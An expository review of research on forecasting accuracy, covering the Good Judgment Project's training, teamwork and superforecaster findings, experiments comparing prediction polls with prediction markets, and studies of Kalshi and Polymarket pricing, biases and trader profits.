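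In IARPA's forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% in the first season and 78% in the second, and beat rival universities by 30% to 70%, according to Tetlock's figures, quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). These percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score. IARPA stopped funding the other groups after the second season, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

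That victory doesn't show which of the Project's methods worked, because the groups had different forecasters as well as different methods. The experiments inside the Project are more informative, because the researchers assigned volunteers to conditions at random. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons. In the first, 1,593 people received probability training, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. Some worked alone, some alone but able to see how other people's forecasts were distributed, and some in teams. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets. The second season kept the most successful conditions and added teams made up of the first season's best forecasters.

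The volunteers were unrepresentative of the public. They were 83% male, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate education. On a short test of how well people resist tempting wrong answers, they did about as well as MIT students.

IARPA chose the questions. Typical ones were:

- Will Silvio Berlusconi leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012?
- Will North Korea test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012?
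- Will Moody's downgrade Greek government debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011?
- Who will win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012?
- Will China have an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012 with at least 20 infections and five casualties?

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that questions in the first two seasons stayed open for 102 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418. Kokotajlo adds that IARPA picked questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. Forecasters therefore had little chance to show skill at judging very unlikely events, and no question had a deadline decades away.

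### An hour of training

The first season's training took about 45 minutes. The probability module taught people to look for a comparison class (a set of similar past cases that supplies a base rate), to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed people who worked alone through all four seasons. Those with probability training had lower average Brier scores than the untrained each season, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. In the second season, the trained group averaged 0.34 and the untrained group 0.39 on the 0-to-2 scale. These gains are modest, but an organisation could achieve them with an hour of training per person.

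Some of the gain from training may have come from extra effort. Trained forecasters in the third season made 4.27 forecasts per question, against 1.90 for the untrained, and people who update more have more chances to use fresh news. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues still found a benefit from training in the first two seasons after adjusting for how often people updated and when they started. Chang and colleagues also included only people who attempted more than 30 questions, so the randomly assigned groups may not have been comparable after the less committed members dropped out.

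It is less clear which part of the training helped. In the fourth season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes tended to be more accurate, while the training's advice on political reasoning, such as studying the main power players, made no detectable difference. Because forecasters chose which boxes to tick, something other than the principle itself could explain the result for comparison classes. Forecasts citing "post-mortem analysis", for example, scored worse than others, probably because people conduct post-mortems after getting something wrong.

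### Teams, and teams of the best

Team members used a website to share articles and criticise one another's reasoning. The Project had also taught them how to disagree constructively, so the experiment measured the effect of teamwork and those lessons together. The table gives average Brier scores from the second season, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
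|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, working in a team lowered scores by about a fifth, with or without training, which was a larger effect than training had. In the first season, people who worked alone but could see the distribution of other forecasts did better than those who couldn't, but worse than teams. So part of the benefit of teams probably comes from knowing what others think.

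The superforecasters did far better than anyone else. Their forecasts in a question's first week were about as accurate as those of people working alone in its last week. The Project had chosen 60 of them, five from each of the first season's conditions, and split them into five teams of twelve. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

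Unlike the effect of training, the gap between superforecasters and other forecasters was not measured in a randomised experiment. The researchers did not leave a random half of the top performers in ordinary teams, so it is impossible to tell from these scores how much of the gap came from the forecasters' ability and how much from having talented colleagues and a flattering title. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". An organisation that hired a few superforecasters and had them work alone might get only part of the advantage.

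### Whether the best forecasters stayed the best

Aldous's simulations showed that a tournament's winner may owe a lot to luck, so one test of skill is whether top forecasters do well again. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one season to the next, according to Kokotajlo. If the rankings were pure luck, only about 2% would have. Across all forecasters, the correlation between accuracy in one season and the next was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

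The elite teams complicate this evidence because they may have improved their members' scores just as the luck of the previous season wore off. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) ran a test that excluded those teams, using 743 people who took part in both of the first two seasons. After 25 questions had closed, they picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, then compared the two groups on the remaining 174 questions. The early leaders stayed ahead for two years, by an average of about half a standard deviation. Some of that lead may reflect who had been assigned to a team, but luck alone would not have produced it.

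Mellers, Stone and colleagues also looked at what good forecasters had in common. These are the correlations between each trait or habit and the Brier score; a negative number means that people with more of it were more accurate.

| Trait, habit or condition | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Being on a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | −0.30 |
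| Abstract pattern-recognition test | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Probability training | −0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.10 |

Frequent updating has the strongest correlation with accuracy, but people weren't randomly assigned to do it. Perhaps better forecasters enjoyed the work more and came back more often. But when the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the link with updating disappeared, while the links with intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork remained. If frequent updaters were just better forecasters, their first forecasts should have been better too. They more likely gained by noticing that the world had changed. The calibration results of Mellers, Ungar and colleagues fit this explanation. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, compared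 with about 90% in the last fifth.

### Noise, bias and information

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting errors into three parts and illustrates them with coin tosses. Suppose forecasters must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Without any other information, the right answer is 25%.

- A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary because the forecaster has *information*.
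- A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. This is *bias*, an error in a consistent direction.
- A forecaster who hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also says 50% or 0%, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. This is *noise*.

Satopää and colleagues fitted a statistical model of these parts to the Project's forecasts on yes-or-no questions, mainly using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They coded each question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about a fifth of the time. Most groups were biased towards expecting change.

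On the 0-to-1 scale, superforecasters averaged 0.08 and ordinary trained teams 0.14. In the model, about half of the superforecasters' advantage comes from less noise, 30% from less bias and 20% from more information. The estimate for bias is uncertain, since the model gives only a 73% probability that superforecasters were less biased than ordinary teams. For people working alone, almost all the benefit of training came from less noise, even though its designers had meant it to reduce bias.

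Satopää and colleagues suggest that "discipline may matter more than creativity", which differs from the popular picture of superforecasters as people who spot clues that others miss. Consistency does seem easier to teach than insight. But the model counts overconfidence as noise, along with random scatter, and it could misclassify some systematic errors as noise if its assumptions are wrong.

The result is compatible with the earlier finding by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues that superforecasters stood out largely for their discrimination, though the two seem to conflict at first. If two people have the same information but one adds random errors to it, that person's forecasts will be worse at separating events that happen from events that don't.

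In roughly the last ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters underestimated the chance of change and were more biased than ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were trying to climb the leaderboard, for example by reporting 0.5% when they believed 5%. They can't prove that this was the motive, but the theory of leaderboards predicts this distortion.

### Combining the forecasts

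The Project made its official forecasts by statistically combining many people's answers. Its best algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to certain forecasters, chiefly those with good track records. It then pushed the combined probability away from 50%, a step called extremizing.

Suppose four people have answered a question. One said 20% two months ago and hasn't returned. The other three have recently said 60%, 60% and 80%, and the last of them has the best record. A simple average of all four is 55%. Dropping the old forecast and counting the best forecaster twice gives (60 + 60 + 80 + 80) ÷ 4, or 70%. A common formula for extremizing a probability p is

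p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a sets the strength of the push. With p = 0.7 and a = 2, this is 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The algorithm would report 84%, although nobody in the group went above 80%.

Moving an averaged forecast further from 50% can correct for evidence that the forecasters haven't shared. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 70%, because each person has rightly used only the evidence they have. Raising the odds of that average to the power a = 2 gives the correct 84%. If both had read the same article, there would be only one piece of evidence, and the right value would be a = 1, which leaves the average unchanged. The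 best value of a therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. An organiser has to estimate it from resolved questions, and the estimate may be wrong for a new group or subject.

Extremizing also increases the scoring penalty when a forecast is wrong. One question in the first season was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011.

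The best forecasters began at around 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. A forecast of 20% scores 1.28 on the 0-to-2 scale when the event happens. Extremizing it with a = 2 lowers it to 6%, which scores 1.77. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, so good methods can produce worse forecasts on a single question.

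### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Tetlock, as quoted by Kokotajlo, said that the Project beat "a prediction market inside the intelligence community" by 25% or 30%. The best-known version of this claim is broader, that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%. *Book Review* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes those analysts as CIA analysts with access to classified information.

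In the original comparison, Goldstein and colleagues used 139 geopolitical questions. They compared prices in an internal market, where intelligence staff traded with points instead of money, with a statistical combination of recent forecasts from the Project's volunteers, most of whom were not superforecasters. Both the forecasters and the method of combining their forecasts differed, so either could explain the gap.

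Tetlock also said that superforecasters beat the Project's own prediction market, whose volunteer traders had no classified information, by about the same margin. If the two margins are comparable, the analysts' market and the volunteers' market were about equally accurate, and much of the 30% came from selecting forecasters and combining their answers well. A fairer test would apply the same algorithm to both groups. Even so, the result is a little embarrassing for the intelligence agencies, because access to classified information should have given their staff an advantage.

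An internal prediction market also may not represent what analysts tell policymakers, mostly in written reports. A 2018 study compared that market with such reports and found the market more accurate. The reports rarely gave probabilities, so five analysts who hadn't worked on them first wrote down their own forecasts and then estimated the probabilities the reports implied. An analyst who had just settled on 70% may well have interpreted a vague sentence as meaning something close to 70%. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argues that the study does not settle whether the market is more accurate. The claim that superforecasters are 30% better than analysts at the analysts' actual job remains untested.

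### How far the skill carries

Forecasting skill was fairly general within geopolitics. Mellers, Stone and colleagues sorted the questions by region, answer format and how long they were open, and found that people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. Someone who was good at forecasting the eurozone, for example, was likely to be good at forecasting China too. This is the tournament's best evidence that forecasters can move between subjects.

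IARPA looked for questions on which specialised knowledge would matter little, so the tournament was a good test of general judgment but a poor guide to questions that depend on technical details, such as whether a new chip design will work. A few questions involved science, including Arctic sea ice and Ebola, but they were about measurable changes over a few months, for which a careful reader could often find recent figures.

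Long deadlines raise a different problem because the Project's way of finding talent depends on quick results. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the method as starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. Nobody can do this with questions about 2050, so an organiser can only pick people who did well on short questions and hope they are also good at long ones. The training may also help less with long-range questions, since its most promising advice was to start from a comparison class. Forecasters could count earlier clashes to estimate the chance of a lethal clash at sea within four months, but for a technology that has never existed, they would first have to decide what counts as a similar case.

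## Experiments that ran prediction markets and prediction polls side by side

The Good Judgment Project ran prediction markets and prediction polls on the same questions. It randomly assigned most volunteers to one or the other, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from the methods rather than from which people chose to trade.

### More than 2,400 people, assigned at random

Pavel Atanasov, a psychologist on the Project, and his colleagues published the first large comparison in 2017, in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. Some traded through an order book and competed on profits, while others gave probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores. Superforecasters did not take part, because the Project moved them to a separate condition at the end of each season, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show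 Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. *The Good Judgment Project*, by Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, reports a similar result from a test with more than 2,000 people, in which both teams and markets beat averages of individuals. One weakness of a simple average is that it counts forecasts people have stopped updating. Suppose 20 people give a peace deal a 30% chance. The talks then go well, but only five of them return and raise their forecasts to 80%. The average rises only to 42.5% because it still includes the 15 old forecasts. In a market, those five could push the price most of the way to 80% unless someone disagreed enough to trade against them.

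When the researchers weighted and extremized the forecasts, the order reversed and team polls beat the market. In the Scientific American article *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in errors at 10% to 20%. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. In the last few weeks before resolution, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Atanasov suggests some reasons why the polls did well. The algorithm could start giving more weight to skilled forecasters after about twenty questions. It could also give more weight to people who updated often, a habit that a market rewards only once it has produced profits. Traders also have to decide how much to bet, which means judging how much they know compared with everyone else, and people seem to be bad at this. Poll forecasters who called themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate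 than those who claimed less expertise, and in later research Atanasov found that traders often misjudged when to bet heavily.

However, *Research Summary: Prediction Polling* points out that none of the traders worked in teams, which favoured the polls in this comparison. It reports that teamwork improved accuracy by 10%, so teamwork could account for much of the polls' margin. A cleaner test would take both kinds of forecast from the same people.

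### What traders believed and what they paid

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, compared the two methods using the same traders in the tournament's third season. The 535 volunteers in an order-book market had to state their probability for an event before they could confirm an order on it. They worked alone and saw the same prices and offers when they stated their beliefs as when they traded. The researchers then combined the stated beliefs as they would in a poll and compared the result with the market price on 113 yes-or-no questions.

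Traders got no reward for stating their beliefs accurately, but most seem to have taken the question seriously. Only 16% of orders contradicted the trader's stated belief, as when a trader who gave an event a 45% chance offered $65 for a contract that paid $100 if the event happened. Traders with more accurate beliefs also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.55.

The table shows average Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale. Each row of beliefs adds one step to the row above it.

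| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Beliefs, simple average | 0.283 |
| Beliefs, most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| Beliefs, also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Beliefs, also extremized | 0.210 |
| Average of the market price and the final beliefs figure | 0.210 |

Averaging people's answers, whether all of them or only the recent ones, did much worse than the market. The combined answers were more accurate than the market price only when the researchers weighted them by each person's past accuracy, so the paper's subtitle, which refers to the value of "just asking", understates the algorithm's role. The algorithm gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1 and raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. The researchers had chosen these settings using other forecasters' results from an earlier year,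 rather than tuning them to this data. Trading was also concentrated among a few people, with ten of the 535 traders placing about a third of all orders and fifty placing 60%.

The final gap between beliefs and prices was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Dana and colleagues describe it as a 12% reduction in the Brier score, but the averages they report give a reduction of about 7%. They calculate that the gap is like giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%.

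The average of the beliefs and the price beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, a result chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). The average scored no better overall than the beliefs alone, but its lead over the price was clearer because it varied less from question to question. If the price had already reflected everything the traders knew, adding their stated beliefs should not have improved it.

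Some of that improvement is arithmetic. With squared errors, the average of two different forecasts always scores better than the average of their two scores. Here the two scores, 0.227 and 0.210, average about 0.219, so the combination was certain to beat the price because the beliefs were at least as accurate. The beliefs may have helped by cancelling random errors in the price, without containing any fact that traders had kept out of it. Either way, the price was not the best forecast available from those traders. For someone who already has a market, asking traders for their beliefs is an easy way to improve the forecast. These scores give no sign that someone who already has a good poll would gain from adding a market.

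The published correction, *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2023), concerns one graph and doesn't affect any of these findings. The original graph plotted both answers to every question, which made it look artificially symmetrical. The corrected graph shows that prices were mostly higher than the combined beliefs about the same event. Both methods overestimated the chance of events early on. Events that the market priced at 41% to 50% in the first half of the time a question was open happened only about a quarter of the time.

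### When the beliefs helped most

The beliefs' advantage came entirely from the first half of each question's life, when they scored 0.232 and prices scored 0.271. In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues also fitted a model of the difference between the two scores:

price score − belief score = −0.042 + 0.197 × spread + 0.014 × months to resolution

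The spread is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, as a fraction of the payout. A positive result means the beliefs were more accurate. With no spread, the two methods are equally accurate three months before resolution. With a 10-point spread, they are equally accurate about seven weeks before resolution, and the beliefs are more accurate any earlier than that. Wide spreads usually mean that few people are trading, so this roughly matches the theory of thin markets.

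Dana and colleagues looked for the cause of the early gap but did not find a clear one. One possibility was that traders avoided tying up their play money for months. That would have hurt calibration by distorting how far prices moved towards 0 or 100, but the prices' early weakness was mostly in discrimination. Another possibility was that well-informed people made offers that nobody accepted, which would have kept their information out of the price. But adding the beliefs behind those offers did not make the combined beliefs any more accurate.

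In a simulation, the researchers added beliefs to the price only during each question's first 30 days. These made up 30% of the days in the data, but adding beliefs on them lowered the score from 0.227 to 0.218, about half the improvement from adding beliefs throughout. An organisation with an internal market could therefore poll its traders when a question opens and then rely on trading alone.

### A better market design

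Both studies compared polls with order-book markets. In the third season, the Project also ran a market with an automated market maker. Atanasov and colleagues report the comparison in their 2024 paper. They randomly assigned 664 people to the order book and 679 to the automated market, on the same 147 questions. A typical question attracted about 80 traders in the order book and 74 in the automated market, with around 300 orders in each.

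The automated market scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245, where lower is better, a difference of 14% that would arise by chance about one time in forty. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders. It lagged most when questions were new, and the two markets were almost tied by the time questions resolved. This pattern fits Robin Hanson's aim of making markets work with few participants. But traders chose which questions to trade on, and low activity was only weakly correlated with the size of the gap (0.17), so something else about the unpopular questions could explain the pattern.

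Switching to a better market design reduced errors by about as much as switching from the order book to a team poll had in the 2017 experiment. The polls in that experiment had beaten a real market, but one whose design was relatively poor for a crowd of that size.

### Superforecasters in both systems

In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared team polls with automated markets, running each separately with superforecasters and with everyone else. The superforecasters included people who had reached the top 2% by trading. The scores cover 136 questions and use the 0-to-2 scale.

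| Crowd | Prediction market | Team prediction poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using superforecasters cut the score by about a fifth in both systems, even though these crowds were less than a third the size of the others. Polls did slightly better than markets with both kinds of crowd, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Atanasov and colleagues call this a statistical tie, but that doesn't show the systems are equally accurate. They estimate that polls lower the score by 0.015, with a standard error of 0.010, so the 95% range runs from polls being about 0.035 better to markets being about 0.005 better. The best guess is still that polls have a modest advantage, but 136 questions are too few to confirm it.

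The choice of people also mattered more than the choice of algorithm. A simple average of the superforecasters' answers scored 0.166, well ahead of the 0.203 that the full algorithm got from ordinary teams. Simple averages from just two superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people, scored 0.176 on average. The market beat a simple average of the poll among ordinary forecasters, where the average scored 0.228, but among superforecasters the simple average did slightly better. Markets can give better forecasters more influence, but this may help less when nearly everyone in the market is good.

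Prices in the superforecasters' market stayed too close to 50%. Atanasov and colleagues extremized them with a strength of 1.32, the setting that had worked best on the previous season's automated market. The score fell from 0.173 to 0.161, which removed most of the gap with the poll. Extremizing had not helped the order-book prices that Dana and colleagues studied, so the problem may have come from the automated market's settings, under which large trades were needed to move prices.

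The Project did not assign superforecasters to the two systems at random. Of the 107 people who were already superforecasters in the third season, 85 chose to stay in the team polls and 22 chose the market. Most newly promoted superforecasters went to the system that resembled the one they had come from. This probably favoured the polls, because returning superforecasters had scored about 0.025 better than most newcomers in the third season, and they made up 61% of the polls' crowd against 18% of the market's. The superforecasters in the polls also worked in teams, while those in the market traded alone. Either difference could account for a gap of 0.017.

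Polls were better at measuring the skill of ordinary forecasters. Rankings from one season to the next had a correlation of 0.38 in polls and only 0.20 in markets, probably because a single large bet can largely determine a trader's ranking. The market seemed to identify the very best forecasters as well as the polls did. Superforecasters who had qualified by trading were about as accurate as other new superforecasters when they all forecast in the same polls. However, only 21 people had qualified by trading, so a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed.

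### Play money and small crowds

All of these markets used play money, and a typical question had fewer than a hundred traders. Tetlock expected finance specialists to object, and conceded in *Superforecasting*, "They may be right. It is a testable idea, and worth testing" (quoted in *Against prediction markets*). Atanasov wrote in Scientific American that nobody knew whether strong financial incentives and thousands of traders would close the gap.

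Money and heavier trading would probably help, because money gives people a reason to do research and a busier market has narrower spreads. In the model that Dana and colleagues fitted, narrowing the spread from 20 points to 2 would improve prices relative to beliefs by about 0.035, twice the overall gap between them. That calculation assumes that narrower spreads cause better prices, which the data cannot establish.

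Dana and colleagues are less convinced that money was the problem. They cite earlier work in which play-money markets were as accurate as real-money ones, and evidence that busy real-money markets can attract naive traders at informative moments, pushing prices further from what the evidence justifies. More money may bring in both better information and worse traders, and these experiments can't show which effect is larger.

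A reader's comment under *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, Hanson's reply to the 2024 paper, raises a different concern, about competing interests. Mellers and Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper, founded Good Judgment Inc, which sells forecasts, but the paper declares no competing financial interests. The researchers also had more experience improving polls than running exchanges. However, they published the tournament's data, and their 2024 result was more favorable to markets than their earlier work.

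### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks most comparisons of this kind rest on a misunderstanding of what a market is for. In *Forum = Meta-Method*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes methods, which are ways of doing something, from forums, which are ways of choosing who gets to do it. A recipe is a method for making dinner, while competition among restaurants is a forum, because it rewards whoever finds a good recipe. Averaging a crowd's opinions and using a statistical model are both methods of forecasting, and a prediction market is a forum where people who believe in either method can bet on it.

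On this view, a better polling algorithm is no argument against markets, because its owner should trade on its forecasts, profiting from traders with worse methods, until the price matches the algorithm. The Project's experiments compared a crowd that traded with a crowd that answered questions. They did not allow this kind of trading, since each volunteer took part in only one system per season and the algorithm could not trade.

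Hanson made the same complaint about a contest at the magazine *New Scientist*, in which about 25 staff members traded on how well each issue would sell while other contestants used statistics or paid online workers. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that the market would have worked best if its traders could see the other contestants' forecasts. To test his claim fairly, researchers would need to show traders a poll's forecasts and check whether the market price then became more accurate than the poll. None of the three studies did this. In a reply in the blog's comments, a writer who is apparently Hanson agrees that researchers should compare forums directly, on both accuracy and the resources they use.

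Hanson's defence depends on whether the poll's owner could win enough money by trading. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and a good poll gives a probability of 60%. If the owner can buy 500 shares at an average of 55 cents before the price reaches 60, the expected profit is $25. Nobody would recruit and score hundreds of forecasters for that. With 5 million shares on the same terms, the expected profit would be $250,000, which might well justify the effort. The defence is therefore strong for popular contracts but weak for obscure ones, unless a sponsor subsidises the trading.

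The same problem affects any plan to fill a real exchange with superforecasters. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, Hanson notes that successful speculators make most of their profits from less skilled ones. If an exchange admitted only the best traders, they would have much less to win and less reason to do the work. The superforecasters' market avoided this problem because nobody was trading for a living. A real-money version would probably need a subsidy, which its sponsor could spend on a poll instead.

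These experiments show that a well-run poll can match or beat a small play-money market on geopolitical questions lasting a few months. They provide little evidence about the wider range of questions that polls can cover, because researchers can compare the two methods only on questions that a market contract could also settle. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to a large real-money market, so evidence on those markets comes mostly from trading records and from comparisons between people who chose different platforms. For example, Good Judgment reports in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* that its superforecasters did better than Polymarket on central-bank decisions, but the company was evaluating its own product and the comparison covered only one subject.

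## What real-money prediction markets cover, and how accurate they are

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, exchanged $53 billion of contracts in July 2026, about twice as much as in May. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, attributes most of the growth to sports, and the growth coincided with the men's football World Cup. These markets have the real money and large crowds that the Good Judgment Project's markets lacked, but people trade only on the questions that interest them.

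### Where the money goes

The table shows how trading divides by subject. The first two columns come from Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) and cover July 2024 to April 2026. The last column comes from Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) and covers November 2022 to March 2026.

| Subject | Kalshi, share of volume | Polymarket, share of volume | Polymarket, share of money paid |
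|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 39% | 36.8% |
| Politics, including elections | 4% | 32% | 28.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% | 25.2% |
| Everything else | 9% | 10% | 9.5% |

"Everything else" includes economics, science and AI. On Polymarket, finance accounted for 3.4% of the money paid over more than three years, and technology for 1.1%, or $260 million.

Headline trading volumes overstate how much money people stake, because they usually count each contract at the $1 it might pay. A trader who buys 100 contracts at 5 cents each spends $5 but adds $100 to the volume. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied 588 million Polymarket trades with a total volume of $67 billion, for which buyers paid only about $25 billion.

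Sports dominate trading volume partly because matches end quickly. Someone who stakes $100 on a match every day and breaks even generates at least $36,500 of volume in a year, while the same $100 held in a contract on next year's inflation adds only $100. Matches also attract people who enjoy betting, who in turn attract professional traders. Politics made up 90% of Kalshi's volume in October and November 2024, before the exchange offered sports.

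A famous enough contest can attract heavy trading even if it won't resolve for years, but few questions in science or public policy are that famous. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that trading on the 2026 US midterms reached $2.7 billion. By then, people had already traded $3.1 billion on the 2028 presidential race, which won't pay out for two years.

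### How closely prices match outcomes

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They recorded each contract's final price and, where possible, its price on each of the ten days before. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. However, cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. On average, buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias.

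The bias matters much more to a buyer than to someone reading prices as forecasts. Bürgi and colleagues estimate from a fitted line that events priced at 5 cents happen about 3.4% of the time, events at 50 cents about half the time, and events at 95 cents about 96.5% of the time. An error of 1.6 percentage points costs the buyer of a 5-cent contract almost a third of the stake, but it worsens the Brier score by only about 0.0002 on the 0-to-1 scale. The bias appeared even in the fifth of contracts with the highest trading volume.

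On Polymarket, the size and even the direction of the longshot bias depend on how researchers average the results. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted purchases by money spent, those below 10 cents lost 19% on average, though the margin of error included zero. When they counted each contract once, the loss was 6%. But a party nomination can have dozens of contracts, one for each candidate, and all but one must lose. When they counted each such group once, long shots made a 4% profit. In sports, long shots made money even without this grouping.

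Other studies also find that accuracy varies with the type of contract. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analyzed 23 million Kalshi trades on who would win sports matches and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so just before it expired. Parlays, which pay only if several results all come true, cost more than the individual prices justified, and the excess grew with the number of results. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that calibration on both exchanges differs by subject, time to resolution and size of trade. A single accuracy figure for prediction markets is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of a particular price.

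### Who profits

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait for someone to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accepted offers that were already there. Kalshi shows the same split. The average contract lost 10% for those who posted the offer and 31% for those who accepted it. (Both averages can be negative because they give a 5-cent contract as much weight as a 95-cent one.)

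Most participants lose money. A Bloomberg analysis from April 2026, carried by The Edge Singapore, found that over 100,000 Polymarket accounts had lost at least $1,000 since the start of 2025, almost twice as many as had gained that much. Practice doesn't seem to be enough to make traders profitable. Pew Research Center found that the typical user who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks lost around $140.

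*How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a City AM article by one of the researchers behind a study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts, argues that prices are accurate because of an informed minority, not the crowd. If so, a market gives more weight to better forecasters, roughly as the Good Judgment Project's algorithm did, but the money that rewards them comes from the majority, who lose. Contracts on obscure subjects, such as chip supply or drug-resistant bacteria, attract few of these losing traders.

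### Kalshi against professional economists

Kalshi's economic contracts can be tested more closely because professionals forecast the same numbers. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, compared Kalshi's prices since 2022 with the Bloomberg consensus (a summary of economists' forecasts) and with federal funds futures (contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rate). The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of each source's forecasts on the day of the announcement.

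| What they forecast | Professional or futures forecast | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's perfect record on interest rates beats that of futures because of a single meeting, in September 2024, when its traders correctly thought a half-point cut more likely than a quarter-point one. On inflation and unemployment, Diercks and colleagues made 18 comparisons between Kalshi and the Bloomberg consensus, using different summaries of Kalshi's prices and two measures of error. Three comparisons, all on headline inflation, favoured Kalshi at the 10% significance level, and none favoured Bloomberg. Chance alone would produce about two significant results, in either direction. Kalshi therefore seems about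 as accurate as the economists in the consensus, whose forecasts its traders can read before they trade.

Five months before a Federal Reserve meeting, Kalshi's prices were about as accurate as the New York Fed's survey of market professionals. They are still useful because they update all day, while the survey appears only every six weeks or so. They also show a range of possible outcomes, and for unemployment and core inflation, no other market gives a comparable range.

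The City AM article says that, a day before earnings announcements, prediction markets were right 78% of the time and Wall Street analysts 62%. This claim needs more caution because large US companies beat analysts' published estimates about three times in four, so anyone who always predicted a beat might do nearly as well as the market.

### What trading records cannot show

None of these studies had a control group, so they can't show whether trading itself improves forecasts. Testing that would require similar people to forecast the same events at the same times without trading or seeing the price. Traders read polls, statistical models and other people's forecasts, and much of a price's accuracy may come from those sources. Hanson would say that markets are meant to combine such information, but an accurate price is still weak evidence of how accurate the market would be without it.

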